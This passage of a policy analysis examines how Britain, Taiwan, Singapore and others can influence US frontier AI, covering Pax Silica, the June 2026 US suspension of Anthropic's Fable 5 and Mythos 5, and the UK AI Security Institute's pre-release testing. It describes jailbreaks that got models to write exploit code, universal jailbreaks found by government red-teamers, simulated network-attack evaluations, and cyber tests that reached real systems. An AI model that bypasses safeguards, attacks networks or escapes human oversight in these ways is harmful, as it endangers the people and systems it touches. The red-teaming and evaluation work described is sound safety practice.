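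Israel's chip designers did not keep it out of the second tier. There is also no public evidence that they got it out, because the Trump administration dropped the rule for every country at once. Israel returned to its position under the 2023 rules without any visible concession. A country can gain a good deal when US policy changes, but the next change may be less favourable. The security conditions for data centres and model weights disappeared along with the quotas, and no government is known to have asked the United States to keep them.

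### Pax Silica and its members

The Trump administration preferred to bring countries together by invitation. On 12 December 2025 it launched Pax Silica, a declaration on the supply chains behind AI. Jacob Helberg, the State Department's under secretary for economic affairs, led the effort. The signatories want to cooperate on everything from minerals and energy to chips, data centres and frontier models, and to screen investments and protect sensitive technology. Their concern is China, though the declaration does not name it.

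Britain, Israel and Singapore signed Pax Silica at the start. Canada attended only as a guest, according to NE Global's *U.S. launches “Pax Silica” initiative to unleash AI potential*. Sources disagree on the early membership. Taipei Times (2026) reports eight original signatories, while Atlantic Council's *Three elements Trump’s ‘Pax Silica’ needs to succeed* (2026) reports eleven. NE Global lists the Netherlands as a founder, but Focus Taiwan's *U.S. urges trusted partners to safeguard AI technologies at summit* (2026) lists it with Germany and the European Union among the nine that joined in June 2026.

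Taiwan's position is the oddest because it makes the chips that the initiative is about but has not signed the declaration. On 27 January 2026, its representatives signed a separate statement with the United States endorsing the declaration's principles. Taipei Times reported that Helberg called this a "major milestone" but gave no date for full membership. A month earlier, he had asked a reporter for room to let "sensitive conversations" take place. Focus Taiwan still described Taiwan as a "non-signatory participant" at the June summit. The most likely reason Taiwan has not signed is that some members did not want to sign an international document next to it.

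According to Bean's *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica*, the initiative had 24 member countries by the summer, plus the EU and Taiwan. Bean supports it but lists the usual criticisms that it binds nobody, lacks focus, revolves around the United States and leaves out Canada and Mexico. He found few tangible results, mainly a training scheme with Stanford University and a project to verify cargo, starting in Panama.

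The funding is also uncertain. In March 2026 the State Department said it intended to put $250 million into a Pax Silica fund. Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains as Questions Remain* (2026) could not establish how much of this money Congress had approved or the department had spent. It also could not confirm by mid-November that anyone had won the cargo system contract, which is worth up to $50 million.

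On 15 November, ten members, including Britain, Israel and Singapore, signed a more detailed San Francisco Declaration. The Netherlands, the EU and Taiwan did not sign. The declaration proposes five working groups, including one on "safe harbours" and supply-chain hubs, which would suit Singapore, and one on security and resilience. More than half of the initiative's members did not sign, so an inner circle seems to be forming.

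### The missing safety terms

Neither the original *Pax Silica Declaration*, which NE Global printed in full, nor a later version on a Lithuanian government website has any terms on testing AI models, reporting accidents, sharing safety research or delaying a dangerous release. The signatories recognise that "trustworthy systems are essential" to their security, but in context this refers to suppliers they can trust, and the declaration does not require anyone to show that a model is trustworthy.

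The June summit also produced a *Joint Statement on AI Opportunity Partnership*, which 35 economies signed. The signatories promise to help companies "test, deploy, and scale" their products and aim for a "pro-growth regulatory environment". MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026) summarises this as a commitment to pro-growth policies over strict regulation. The statement is not binding, so a signatory could still pass a law requiring outside tests, but American officials or a developer's lobbyists could cite the statement against a minister who proposed one.

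The San Francisco Declaration comes a little closer to addressing AI safety. Times of Oman's *US, India and 8 other nations sign San Francisco Declaration* (2026) describes a plan to protect software, knowledge and other sensitive technology from theft and hostile buyers. The plan could well cover model weights, and keeping those away from criminals is a safety measure, but it would do nothing about a model that its developer has made badly.

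The Commerce Department's summary of the January agreement with Taiwan covers investment, credit, tariffs and industrial parks. Singapore's enforcement and Taiwan's listing of Huawei both concern who gets the chips. The only safety measures in the published terms of all these arrangements, including the bilateral deals, are meant to keep technology from unauthorized users, and the strongest of them ended when the United States dropped the January 2025 rule.

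This doesn't prove that host countries lacked the power to get more, because there is no public sign that any of them asked for it. One reason may be that trade and economic officials negotiated most of these texts, and they had tariffs and factories to worry about. Singapore is a partial exception, because it sent a senior official from its digital ministry, which is also responsible for AI safety. According to Singapore Law Watch, he welcomed the declaration as "forward-looking" and spoke of harnessing AI for the public good, but the text he signed included nothing on how to do that.

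### Influence gained and leverage given away

Supporters of joining can point to the wording, which became milder between the two versions of the declaration.

| Subject | December 2025 | Later version |
|---|---|---|
| Dependence on others | "coercive dependencies" | "excessive dependencies" |
| Subsidised production | "state-backed overcapacity" | "overcapacity" |
| Protecting technology | "coordinating the enforcement" of policies | "cooperation on the enforcement" of policies |
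| Data networks | "only" trusted ones, free from control by countries of concern | Trusted ones |
| President Trump | Recalls his call for a new economic diplomacy | No mention |

These changes make the text easier to sign for a government that trades with China or has voters who dislike Trump. Somebody presumably asked for them, though no public record identifies who. If the requests came from countries that had not yet joined, those countries had influence because they could still stay out, and they lost it when they signed.

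The Dutch experience also suggests that membership brings few benefits. The Netherlands joined in June 2026 and was still fighting the MATCH Act five months later. Taiwan got its tariff deal without signing the declaration.

A more basic objection is that the members have agreed to make each member easier to replace. They want to reduce "single points of failure", which is what TSMC and ASML are to their customers. If the plan works, American companies will have more suppliers and the host countries will have less to bargain with. Elcano Royal Institute's *Pax Silica* argues that the United States will favour the allies that give it control over bottlenecks. In that case, a host would be most welcome in the group while its asset was scarce, but the asset would gradually become less scarce as the group succeeded.

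Bean describes Pax Silica as a hub-and-spoke arrangement, in which the United States makes separate agreements with each partner. He considers this a strength because the United States can draw on what each partner does best. But it weakens the partners' bargaining position, since each negotiates alone with a much larger country and they have little opportunity to combine their demands.

Still, the declaration doesn't oblige Taiwan to move a factory or Singapore to disclose its companies' records, so it is easy to overstate what a country gives up by signing. The January tariff deal and the threat of chip duties do far more to shift production, and Taiwan would face both whether or not it joined. Singapore may have more to lose than the others, because its influence depends on being acceptable to both China and the United States. It signed the original text, which had harsher language about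 "countries or entities of concern".

Host countries might also use their membership to propose common standards for protecting model weights from theft, which none has yet tried. Britain, Israel and Singapore can all take part in the proposed working group on security and resilience, and any of them could raise the idea there. The United States would give up little by agreeing, the proposal fits the group's stated purpose, and American officials wrote similar standards themselves in January 2025. Asking for tests of what the models can do would be harder, because so many governments have just promised to keep regulation light.

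## The suspension of Anthropic's models in June 2026

On 12 June 2026, the United States barred citizens of every foreign country from using two of the world's most capable AI models. The order included Britain, Israel and Singapore, which had joined Pax Silica exactly six months earlier. Its uniform coverage made it an unplanned experiment. If hosting a laboratory or a chip industry gave a country any protection, that country should have kept its access or regained it sooner than others.

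### Eighteen days

On 9 June, Anthropic released two versions of the same model. Fable 5 went to the public, with strong safeguards against use in cyberattacks. Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, went to a few partners in Project Glasswing, a programme for organisations that use Anthropic's models to find and fix flaws in important software.

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) recounts that Amazon researchers found a jailbreak, a way around Fable's safeguards. Their prompts got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and write code showing how to exploit one of them. An American official told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that the administration had tried and failed to get Anthropic to pause the release. But a person close to the company said in a Reuters story carried by the Miami Herald that the government had helped test Fable and approved it.

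Lutnick, the commerce secretary, then sent Anthropic a letter barring all foreign nationals from both models, including those living in the United States or working for Anthropic. The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched the models off for everyone.

| Date | What happened | Access outside the United States |
|---|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic releases both models | Fable for the public, Mythos for selected partners |
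| 12 June | The letter arrives at 5:21 pm in Washington, and Anthropic disables both models | None |
| 26 June | The Commerce Department frees Mythos for listed American organisations | Only for some foreign employees |
| 30 June | The department lifts the controls on both models | None yet |
| 1 July | Fable returns worldwide | Fable restored, many Mythos partners still waiting |

The official also told Axios that the models had to stay locked down until American national security agencies had strengthened their own defences, which might take a few weeks. By that standard, the state of British or Canadian defences would not affect when those countries got the models back.

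### A letter to one company

The Commerce Department usually controls a technology by publishing a rule that names it. It can also send a private letter telling a single company that it needs a licence for certain exports. Just Security notes that the department has sent these "is-informed" letters fairly regularly to American companies that sell chips and chip-making equipment to China. The department did not publish its letter to Anthropic.

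*Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Mayer Brown, identifies two legal grounds in the letter. The first is a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The second is a regulation on exports that might reach the military-intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia. That regulation is tied to particular countries, yet the letter required a licence for every foreign person worldwide, which the firm calls unprecedented.

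It is also doubtful that using Fable from abroad counts as an export. A customer in Britain sends a question to a server and gets text back, while the model's weights stay in the data centre. In three advisory opinions between 2009 and 2014, the department said that remote use of cloud software is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. Congress was considering a bill to give the department power over remote access, which suggests that the department did not already have it. Even the January 2025 rule on AI chips had covered only model weights.

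Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued to overturn the order. The US government lifted the controls while the case was still pending, so it can plausibly claim the same power again.

### What allies asked for and what they got

There is no public sign that the United States consulted any ally before it sent the letter. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs American export controls, told a congressional committee that other American agencies had not reviewed the order and did not need to, according to S&P Global (2026). Since the United States did not formally consult its own agencies, it is unlikely to have formally consulted its allies.

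Britain spent the following weekend lobbying for an exemption. The Next Web's *Britain lobbied Trump for an exemption from the Anthropic AI ban* cites a Telegraph report in which a source close to President Trump said there was "zero chance" of one. Awesome Capital's *Trump officials won’t let G7 access Anthropic’s most advanced AI models* (2026), a repost of a New York Post story, quotes an official who called an exemption even for a G7 ally "completely illogical". Refusing everyone was at least consistent if the fear was that the models would leak to hostile intelligence services. Neither article mentions anything Britain offered in return or might have withheld.

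At the G7 summit in Évian, which opened on 15 June, several governments tried a broader approach. Rose, Rinke and Payne, in *Donald Trump and G7 leaders discuss AI access deal for trusted allies*, report that the governments and Lutnick discussed a scheme for "trusted partners", which could be countries or companies. President Macron took up the idea with AI executives, but RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* found that the talks produced nothing conclusive. On 26 June the Commerce Department did approve a list of trusted partners. The list included more than 100 companies and institutions, according to South China Morning Post's *US eases ban on AI model Mythos feared to aid cyberattacks* (2026), and Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) notes that all of them were American.

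The same letter exempted the foreign employees of those organisations and of Anthropic, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). A British researcher in Anthropic's London office could presumably use Mythos 5 again while the company still needed a licence to supply Britain's cybersecurity agency. Of everything in the episode, this exemption comes closest to showing that hosting talent helps, though it helped because Anthropic needed its staff, not because Britain bargained for them. A similar order covering Gemini would lock many of DeepMind's London researchers out of the model they work on, so Google would have good reason to fight it. Google's lobbying might then give Britain some protection.

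The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had helped test Fable's safeguards before the launch. It is not publicly known whether it kept access during the suspension. Nobody has reported an exception for it, and Chatham House lists foreign safety institutes among those affected by the American restrictions, without naming any. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) shows that the institute was testing frontier models on 28 July, and MLex's *OpenAI, Anthropic incident prompts UK evaluation overhaul as AI risk shifts* (2026) confirms that these included Anthropic's, but the controls had ended four weeks earlier. There is also no report that American officials asked the institute how serious the jailbreak was, although its staff knew the safeguards well.

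There is almost as little evidence about the organisations in "more than 15 countries" that, according to Rose and colleagues, had access to Mythos before the order. Anthropic promised in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that its other models would keep working, so organisations with the version announced in April may have kept it. But Axios wrote that the loss had stunted allies' cyber capabilities. The European Union fared worst. Anthropic offered it access in early June after weeks of negotiation, and it lost that access within days. When the controls ended, Anthropic was still working with the US government to restore Mythos 5 to its partners abroad.

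### How governments responded

Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, was careful not to blame the United States. *Canadian Prime Minister Mark Carney warns U.S. restrictions on new Anthropic AI* (Gillies and Ma, 2026) quotes him as saying that "nobody has done anything wrong" but that Canada would be wrong not to diversify. Trade probably explains some of this restraint. More than 70% of Canada's exports go to the United States, and the North American trade agreement was up for renewal, with talks planned at the same summit.

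*Cut off from the world's most powerful AI, Britain leans on Trump* (Ingham, 2026) reports that Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, complained that the country did not treat the loss of AI access as seriously as other threats to its sovereignty. In the House of Lords, Baroness Lloyd said the government wanted "to bring to the table technologies that no one else can do without", according to Computer Weekly's *US suspension of Anthropic models prompts AI sovereignty calls*. Her aim was to gain bargaining power, which suggests that the government did not think it had enough.

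There is little evidence that the suspension led to new public money or institutions in the following three months. Britain's £500 million Sovereign AI Fund already existed. On 3 June, nine days before the order, the European Commission proposed tripling the EU's data-centre capacity (Nolan, 2026, *The shutdown of Anthropic's Mythos model sparks a global scramble*). Britain's plan to work on AI security with other middle powers dated from April. RUSI does mention a new plan for a "fully sovereign" British frontier model, but it came from industry, including BAE Systems and Babcock.

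In August, the University of Surrey's *Frontier AI access is a growing national security question for the UK* (2026) recommended that Britain negotiate guarantees of access with other governments instead of relying on commercial contracts. A contract with Anthropic gives Britain little protection against an order that Anthropic has to obey. A guarantee from the US government would protect it better, though Britain would have to offer something in return.

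No report describes a government threatening to withhold chips, machines, researchers or data centres. Leicht told Axios (*The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown*, 2026) that no other country was close enough to the United States in data centres or chip production to make the administration reconsider. He is right about countries that might build a replacement for Fable, but Taiwan could have done great damage by stopping chip exports. Still, officials in Washington had little reason to fear that Taiwan would take such a risk over a model that was likely to return within weeks.

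Governments mostly asked for access. None seems to have asked for a say in how the United States decides that a model is too dangerous or what the developer must do to fix it. Some of the reaction favoured less attention to safety. Nolan reports that Tom Tugendhat, a former British security minister, criticised Britain for putting safety ahead of building competitive AI.

### The limited release of GPT-5.6

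On the day the Commerce Department eased the controls on Mythos, OpenAI announced that it was delaying the full launch of its GPT-5.6 models at the US government's request. It had shown the government what the models could do and would first release them to a small group of partners whose names it had given to officials. OpenAI called this a "short-term step" towards wider availability in the coming weeks, according to Mayer Brown.

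OpenAI was not under an export order. President Trump's executive order of 2 June had only asked developers to voluntarily submit models for up to 30 days of government testing before release. But OpenAI had just watched its main rival lose its best product for two weeks, and it knew the risk of refusing. It was not a wholly willing participant, since Axios reported that it had called the government's reviews unsustainable.

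Allies may find it harder to resist restrictions like this one than the one on Anthropic. Nobody outside the partner group had built GPT-5.6 into a hospital system or a bank's defences, so no service stopped and fewer people had reason to complain. The public descriptions do not give the partners' nationalities, and it is unclear whether they included any allied government or testing institute.

### Who had leverage in June

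The United States had considerable leverage over Anthropic on safety. To get the controls lifted, the company trained a new classifier (a smaller AI system that screens requests) that blocked Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time. It also promised the US government earlier access to powerful new models and their safeguards, quick warning of serious jailbreaks, and staff and computing power for government tests. Some of these promises extended work already under way, but Anthropic clearly changed a safeguard because it stood to lose something by refusing.

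The new classifier may not have made the world much safer, because Anthropic found that every model it tested, including older and smaller ones, could produce the same demonstration of an attack. The classifier also blocks harmless coding requests more often. Users in allied countries got the same safeguard, and their governments had no part in designing it.

Commercial pressure also pushed the United States towards lifting the order. More than 80 cybersecurity leaders signed an open letter against it, and DW later reported that over 170 technology executives had signed such a letter. Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, told Axios that the order showed officials no longer cared about the strategy behind their own programme to promote American AI abroad (*Trump's AI export strategy runs into Trump's export controls*, 2026). Trump's adviser David Sacks wrote that the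 administration wanted the problem fixed and Fable back on sale "as soon as possible", according to InfoQ (2026).

Allies were lucky that Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality. American customers lost the models too, and their complaints helped the allies' case for lifting the ban. If Anthropic had been able to keep serving Americans, the pressure to lift the ban would have been weaker, and the ban might have lasted much longer. A developer that now builds nationality checks to avoid another total shutdown would make a future ban on foreigners easier to sustain.

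The suspension cannot show whether middle powers' assets are useless or merely untried as leverage, because every country got the same treatment and none used its assets. Eighteen days was too short to pass a law, build a coalition or make a chip licensing threat credible, and governments that expected the ban to end soon had little reason to start. The episode does show that the United States can cut off its allies within hours, and that hosting something valuable did not make it hesitate.

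### Dependence, or a spur to cooperate

Many European politicians took the suspension as proof that Washington has a "kill switch" for AI they depend on, and events in the autumn supported them. In September, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) reported that Britain's institute would not get to test the companies' newest models. In October the White House reversed a decision to block British testing, according to *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026). American officials decided both when Britain lost access and when it regained it.

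On a more hopeful reading, the shock made cooperation among middle powers more likely. Sergey Lagodinsky, a German member of the European Parliament, proposed pooling computing power with Canada, Australia, Singapore and Britain. Jonathan Iwry of the Wharton Accountable AI Lab told Nolan that unilateral control might give the United States more leverage now but encourage allies to depend on it less later. The University of Surrey compares the episode to satellite navigation, where the mere possibility of the United States denying others its GPS signal led Europe to fund its own system, Galileo.

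This is still mostly a forecast. The most concrete British plan after the order was for a national model, and countries that each build their own will have less money to pool. Galileo, Europe's satellite navigation system, is also a discouraging precedent. European governments agreed to fund it in the early 2000s, but it began offering services only in 2016. Britain helped pay for it, then lost access to its encrypted signal after leaving the EU.

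## What the UK AI Security Institute has obtained from developers

The UK AI Security Institute tested Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic considered too dangerous for general release, two months before the June order cut Britain off from Anthropic's best models. People who think a middle power can influence AI safety often cite the institute.

### What the voluntary agreements provide

The institute grew out of a 2023 meeting in Downing Street between the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. They told him that AI's abilities were accelerating, with serious implications for national security, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). Sunak announced the institute that November. Its founding policy paper, the UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), gave it no regulatory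 powers.

When the government replaced "Safety" with "Security" in the institute's name in February 2025, Fortune (2025) reported that the institute would stop studying social harms such as bias and misinformation. The institute remained concerned about AI escaping human control, which was the main subject of its warning to the prime minister in November 2026, although Fortune had wrongly suggested that it was losing interest in that danger.

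OpenAI, Microsoft, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have agreed to share frontier models with the institute before deployment, according to CEPA, a Washington think tank. CEPA does not list Meta or xAI. The full terms are not public, so outsiders cannot tell how much notice a company must give or whether it can object to what the institute publishes.

Some companies give the institute much more than early access to a model. Whittaker's *Government–industry collaboration to improve frontier AI model security* describes voluntary work by OpenAI and Anthropic in 2025 that included "deep system access". OpenAI, for example, let the institute test unreleased prototypes of its safeguards and versions of its models with some guardrails removed. This helps because testers who see only the finished product cannot easily tell whether a refusal comes from the model or from a separate filter that a clever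 user might get around.

A typical test starts when the developer gives the institute's staff remote access to a near-final version of the model. The staff run it through large sets of tasks, many scored automatically, and repeat each task several times because a model's answers vary. Specialists in fields such as biology and hacking also try to get the model to give help it should refuse. The staff then send the developer their findings, ideally early enough for it to fix any problems before release.

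The institute also briefs ministers and allied governments, while the public usually gets a summary without the details that would help an attacker. Parliament has had more trouble getting information. In a September 2026 letter published by UK Parliament, a committee complained that the institute took almost two months to answer a meeting request and then offered a date when MPs would be away.

If a test finds a problem, the developer can fix it, dispute the finding or release the model anyway. No British law requires the developer to act on the result.

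### Staff, money and models tested

The institute has over 100 technical staff, including senior people who used to work at OpenAI and DeepMind. According to CEPA, the institute has evaluated more than 30 frontier models. It has also awarded over £15 million in research grants.

On 24 October 2026 the chancellor, John Healey, announced another £120 million for the institute in his Budget, according to HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026). That is more than the £100 million the government started the effort with in 2023, but the Treasury did not say how many years it must last. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) mentions £500 million, which must also pay for cyber defences and the protection of schools, hospitals and councils.

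These sums are large for a government testing body, but the extra £120 million is less than a thousandth of what Google has pledged to spend on AI this year. The institute could not build its own frontier model, so it depends on developers for the models it examines.

### The Mythos evaluation of April 2026

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. Within a week, the AI Security Institute had published its results in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*.

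In one set of tasks, the model had to break into a practice system and find a hidden piece of text. It succeeded in 73% of the expert-level tasks, none of which any model could complete before April 2025. But each task tests a single skill, while a real attacker has to combine dozens of them. The institute had therefore built The Last Ones, a simulated company network that takes 32 steps to capture and that it estimated would take a human 20 hours.

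Mythos Preview was the first model to capture the whole network, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. The institute also found that Mythos kept improving with more computing power, up to the limit of the test, so these scores probably understate what a patient attacker could do with it.

The simulated network was also an easy target because it had no defenders and there was no penalty for setting off alarms. The institute therefore could not tell whether Mythos would succeed against a well-protected company. The model succeeded in three of only ten attempts, which is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%.

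A month later the institute tested a newer version, which captured the same network in 6 of 10 attempts (Shah 2026, *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*). A difference of that size could easily be luck. The new version also completed Cooling Tower, a simulated attack on industrial equipment, in 3 of 10 attempts, which is better evidence of progress because no model had finished it before.

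In the system card, the safety document that accompanied the announcement, Anthropic explained that it had decided against a general release of Mythos because the model's capabilities had increased so much. The institute published its findings after that decision, and they did not cause it.

The evaluation was more useful to the British government, because ministers could point to tests by their own officials instead of repeating a company's claims about its own product. On 15 April two ministers, Kendall and Jarvis (2026), warned business leaders in an open letter, *AI cyber threats*, that AI models could now do hacking work that used to require rare expertise. Kendall told reporters that many other countries wanted to learn from the institute's work, according to Reuters.

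CEPA claims that the institute was the only non-American body with access to judge the safety of Anthropic's Mythos model. It gives no source, but other reporting fits the claim, at least for governments. The Decoder reported that Germany's cybersecurity agency, the BSI, had discussed Mythos with Anthropic but could not test it, and that other European authorities apparently knew little about the model. The EU's cybersecurity agency began testing a Mythos model only in September. Anthropic's other foreign partners were using Mythos to find flaws in their own software, not to judge the model's safety.

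### Findings that changed a model

The institute's dealings with developers have varied a great deal from one release to the next.

| Model | What the institute got | What the developer did |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, March 2025 | The model, after release | Released it without waiting for British tests |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | Safeguards, months before release | Fixed weaknesses the institute found |
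| Mythos Preview, April 2026 | The model, for cyber tests | Had already decided to limit its release |
| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | The model and its safeguards | Changed the safeguards, but the institute could not check the final version |
| Mythos 5.1, September 2026 | Nothing before release | Released it to approved partners |

The institute's admirers most often cite its work on GPT-5. CEPA reports that the institute found more than a dozen vulnerabilities that would have let users develop biological weapons, and that OpenAI fixed all of them before release. This probably exaggerates the danger, because a gap in the safeguards lets a user get answers that the model should refuse, which is still far from having a weapon. In OpenAI's less dramatic account, the institute began attacking its biological safeguards in May 2025, covering both GPT-5 and the earlier ChatGPT Agent, as part of a continuing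 collaboration that was not tied to any one launch. In both accounts, British officials looked for weaknesses in an American company's product and the company acted on what they found.

Anthropic reported a deeper change that September. The institute had found a universal jailbreak, a single method that defeats a model's safeguards across many kinds of forbidden request. Anthropic redesigned part of its safeguards to deal with the whole class of attack, rather than blocking only that method.

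In the GPT-5.5 tests, the institute's experts developed a universal jailbreak in six hours, according to The Decoder. It worked on every malicious hacking request that OpenAI had supplied for the test. OpenAI then updated its safeguards several times, but a configuration problem kept the institute from checking whether the final version worked, as Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports. OpenAI described the safeguards it released as its strongest to date. That may well be true, but the institute could not confirm it. A regulator could have made OpenAI delay the release until the institute had done so.

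The institute may also have helped to change how a developer describes its own risks. In the *System Card* (2026) for its September models, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk that misaligned models will cause catastrophic harm from "very low" to "low". It attributed the change to recent disclosures about how models had behaved in cybersecurity evaluations. The institute had published some of those disclosures, but Anthropic had also reported incidents of its own.

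No developer is publicly known to have delayed a release because of the institute's findings. The changes the institute has obtained all concern safeguards or risk statements, which a company can revise fairly easily without delaying a launch.

These cases also probably don't show leverage. Developers generally want to know about a jailbreak before criminals find it, so they would have good reason to fix one whoever reported it. The institute does have one mild threat, which is to publish its findings. A report that its staff broke a product's defences in six hours is embarrassing, and a developer might work harder to avoid another. But the institute's staff know that a developer tired of embarrassing reports can stop sharing its models.

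### The models that the institute did not get

Developers were slow to cooperate. In April 2024, five months after the institute launched, Politico reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had not yet let the institute test their models before release. Only DeepMind had come close to doing so. Anthropic shared Claude 3.5 Sonnet with the institute before releasing it that June, and early access became common over the following year.

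On 1 September 2026 Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 without first giving the institute access. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* describes this as the first time Anthropic had left the institute out of its pre-release tests. TNW's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports* adds that comparable American organisations did get access, and that British officials feared a wider turn to protectionism among American AI companies.

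Anthropic gave no public explanation. One possible reason is that the institute's cyber tests unintentionally affected real systems outside the test in July 2026. This damaged the institute's reputation as a safe place to test dangerous models. *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026) reported that Anthropic afterwards paused some of its outside cyber evaluations. The institute limited the damage by publishing a candid investigation of the model's behaviour, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), but not until October.

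The July incident cannot easily explain why American testers still got Mythos 5.1, unless they were doing a different kind of test. The other likely reason is American policy, since the White House was reported in October to have reversed a decision to block British testing. But there was no complete ban in early September, because the institute tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra then, before its public release. The Cabinet Office cited that test when reporters asked about Anthropic.

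TNW suggested judging the episode by Anthropic's next launch. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced that launch on 9 November. The White House had already changed its mind by then, so the launch was a poor test of what Anthropic would choose by itself.

### Why developers let the institute in

DeepMind has not consistently been the institute's most reliable partner, which suggests that hosting the company does not explain the institute's access. In early 2024 DeepMind shared models while its American rivals held back, but a year later it gave the institute Gemini 2.5 Pro only after releasing it. Meanwhile OpenAI and Anthropic, which are based in San Francisco and had no legal duty to Britain, were giving the institute early models and unreleased safeguards. In May 2026 DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI also signed agreements with the American government for tests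 before release, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, although DeepMind's headquarters are not in the United States.

Hosting AI labs may have helped the institute indirectly by giving Britain skilled people to recruit. CEPA notes that the institute hired staff from DeepMind and other leading laboratories, which helped companies trust it.

The testers' skill probably matters a great deal. A company gains little by showing its unreleased model to people who cannot find anything wrong with it, and the institute finds serious problems quickly. Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, wrote on X that the institute had more overall capacity than its American counterpart. The institute can also draw on secret government knowledge about weapons and cyberattacks, which private testers usually lack. But skill cannot fully explain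 the institute's access, because the institute was presumably just as skilled when Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1.

The effects of the institute's early start and its skill are hard to separate, because it used the extra time to hire people and build tests. Herbie Bradley, who helped to set it up, credits its success to early political support as well as money, talent and freedom to operate. The 2023 meeting also gave Sunak a personal connection to the heads of the three labs while they were asking governments to take AI seriously. But the refusals reported in April 2024 suggest that goodwill from that meeting was not enough to get access until the institute had shown what it could do.

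Bradley considers the partnership with the American government "very robust" and attributes this to the Five Eyes, the intelligence-sharing group that the two countries share with Canada, Australia and New Zealand. Membership alone is not enough to get access to models. If CEPA is right about Mythos, the other three members did not get to test it in April. But American trust may be necessary. Between April and September 2026, DeepMind stayed in London and the institute kept its head start, so neither can explain why the institute lost access to an Anthropic model. American policy towards foreign access had changed, and the July incident had given developers a reason to be wary.

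The most plausible explanation is that developers want the institute's help because it is competent, while American policy determines whether they can accept it. A few cases can't confirm this, especially since the companies rarely explain their decisions. Commercial motives probably play a part too. OpenAI and Anthropic are giving a new British biosecurity laboratory up to £200 million in credits to use their models, which suggests that they value good relations with the British government. A friendly government is also a potential customer and is less likely to regulate them.

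### The letter of 29 November

The institute's directors, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, wrote to the prime minister, Andy Burnham, on 29 November 2026 to warn that AI companies were using AI to build their next models and that this seemed to be speeding up development. The government published the four-page *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026) the next day.

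Burnham read two passages to a committee of MPs, according to the transcript published by Byrne, a member of the committee (*Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham*, 2026). The directors believed, though they "remain highly uncertain", that AI's capabilities could outgrow people's ability to oversee and control them. They also wrote that there was "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems (The Straits Times, *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, 2026).

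The newspaper also attributed to the letter the claim that AI that improves itself without human involvement "has come a lot closer in recent months". In the transcript, those words are Burnham's own comment after he finished reading. According to the passage he had just read, it is highly uncertain how far this process would go.

The letter immediately affected British policy. Burnham told the committee that humans had to remain in control of AI, and he made this the basis of the Manchester Compact, an agreement he wants the G20 countries to reach in 2027. He called the institute "a global asset". He had spoken to Anthropic's Dario Amodei and DeepMind's Demis Hassabis the day before the letter's date, and he told MPs that even people in the industry wanted governments to intervene.

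The immediate consequences for developers were a request to be open about what they know and an offer of independent evaluation by the institute. Burnham also suggested that independent experts might work inside the laboratories. That would give outsiders a much better view of how companies use AI to build AI, since testing a nearly finished model reveals little about how it was made. But the companies would have to agree, and Byrne pointed out at the hearing that Anthropic had recently redacted much of the evidence in a report by an outside evaluator.

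### Methods others adopt, and access developers can withdraw

People without access to unreleased models can still use the institute's methods. Its best-known product is Inspect, free software for testing AI models, which it released in 2024. To build a test, a user supplies a set of tasks, a procedure for the model to attempt them and a way of scoring the results. The user can then run the same test on models from different companies, and other people can repeat it. The American evaluation group METR, which tests models for Anthropic and OpenAI, has switched from its own software to Inspect. In June 2026 the institute released more of the software behind its evaluations.

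This is real influence, because a developer whose outside testers and customers all use British methods may find it easiest to use them too. It is also hard to take away, since people who have downloaded the software can keep using it. But a developer can adopt a method and still decide which results to publish and whether to delay a launch because of them. The same will be true of the standards the institute is now preparing for the G20 countries.

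Critics say Mythos 5.1 proves that the voluntary approach does not work. Ed Newton-Rex, who campaigns on AI and creators' rights, argued that an institute relying on volunteers "has no teeth" and that governments should make independent testing compulsory. MPs had similar doubts, and in another September letter published by UK Parliament, a committee asked the government whether voluntary commitments were still sufficient. Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute expects the United States to increasingly treat its AI lead as a security asset, and thinks that any British strategy that relies on the institute for more than two years "is unserious".

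Compulsory testing would answer Newton-Rex's objection better than McBride's. Parliament could require tests before a company sells a model in Britain, but if the US government barred the company from sharing the model, the company would probably have to leave the British market. The law would then give Britain leverage only if the company or the American government cared enough about losing British customers. A voluntary system at least lets the institute help test the models that companies want tested, which so far have included most of the important ones.

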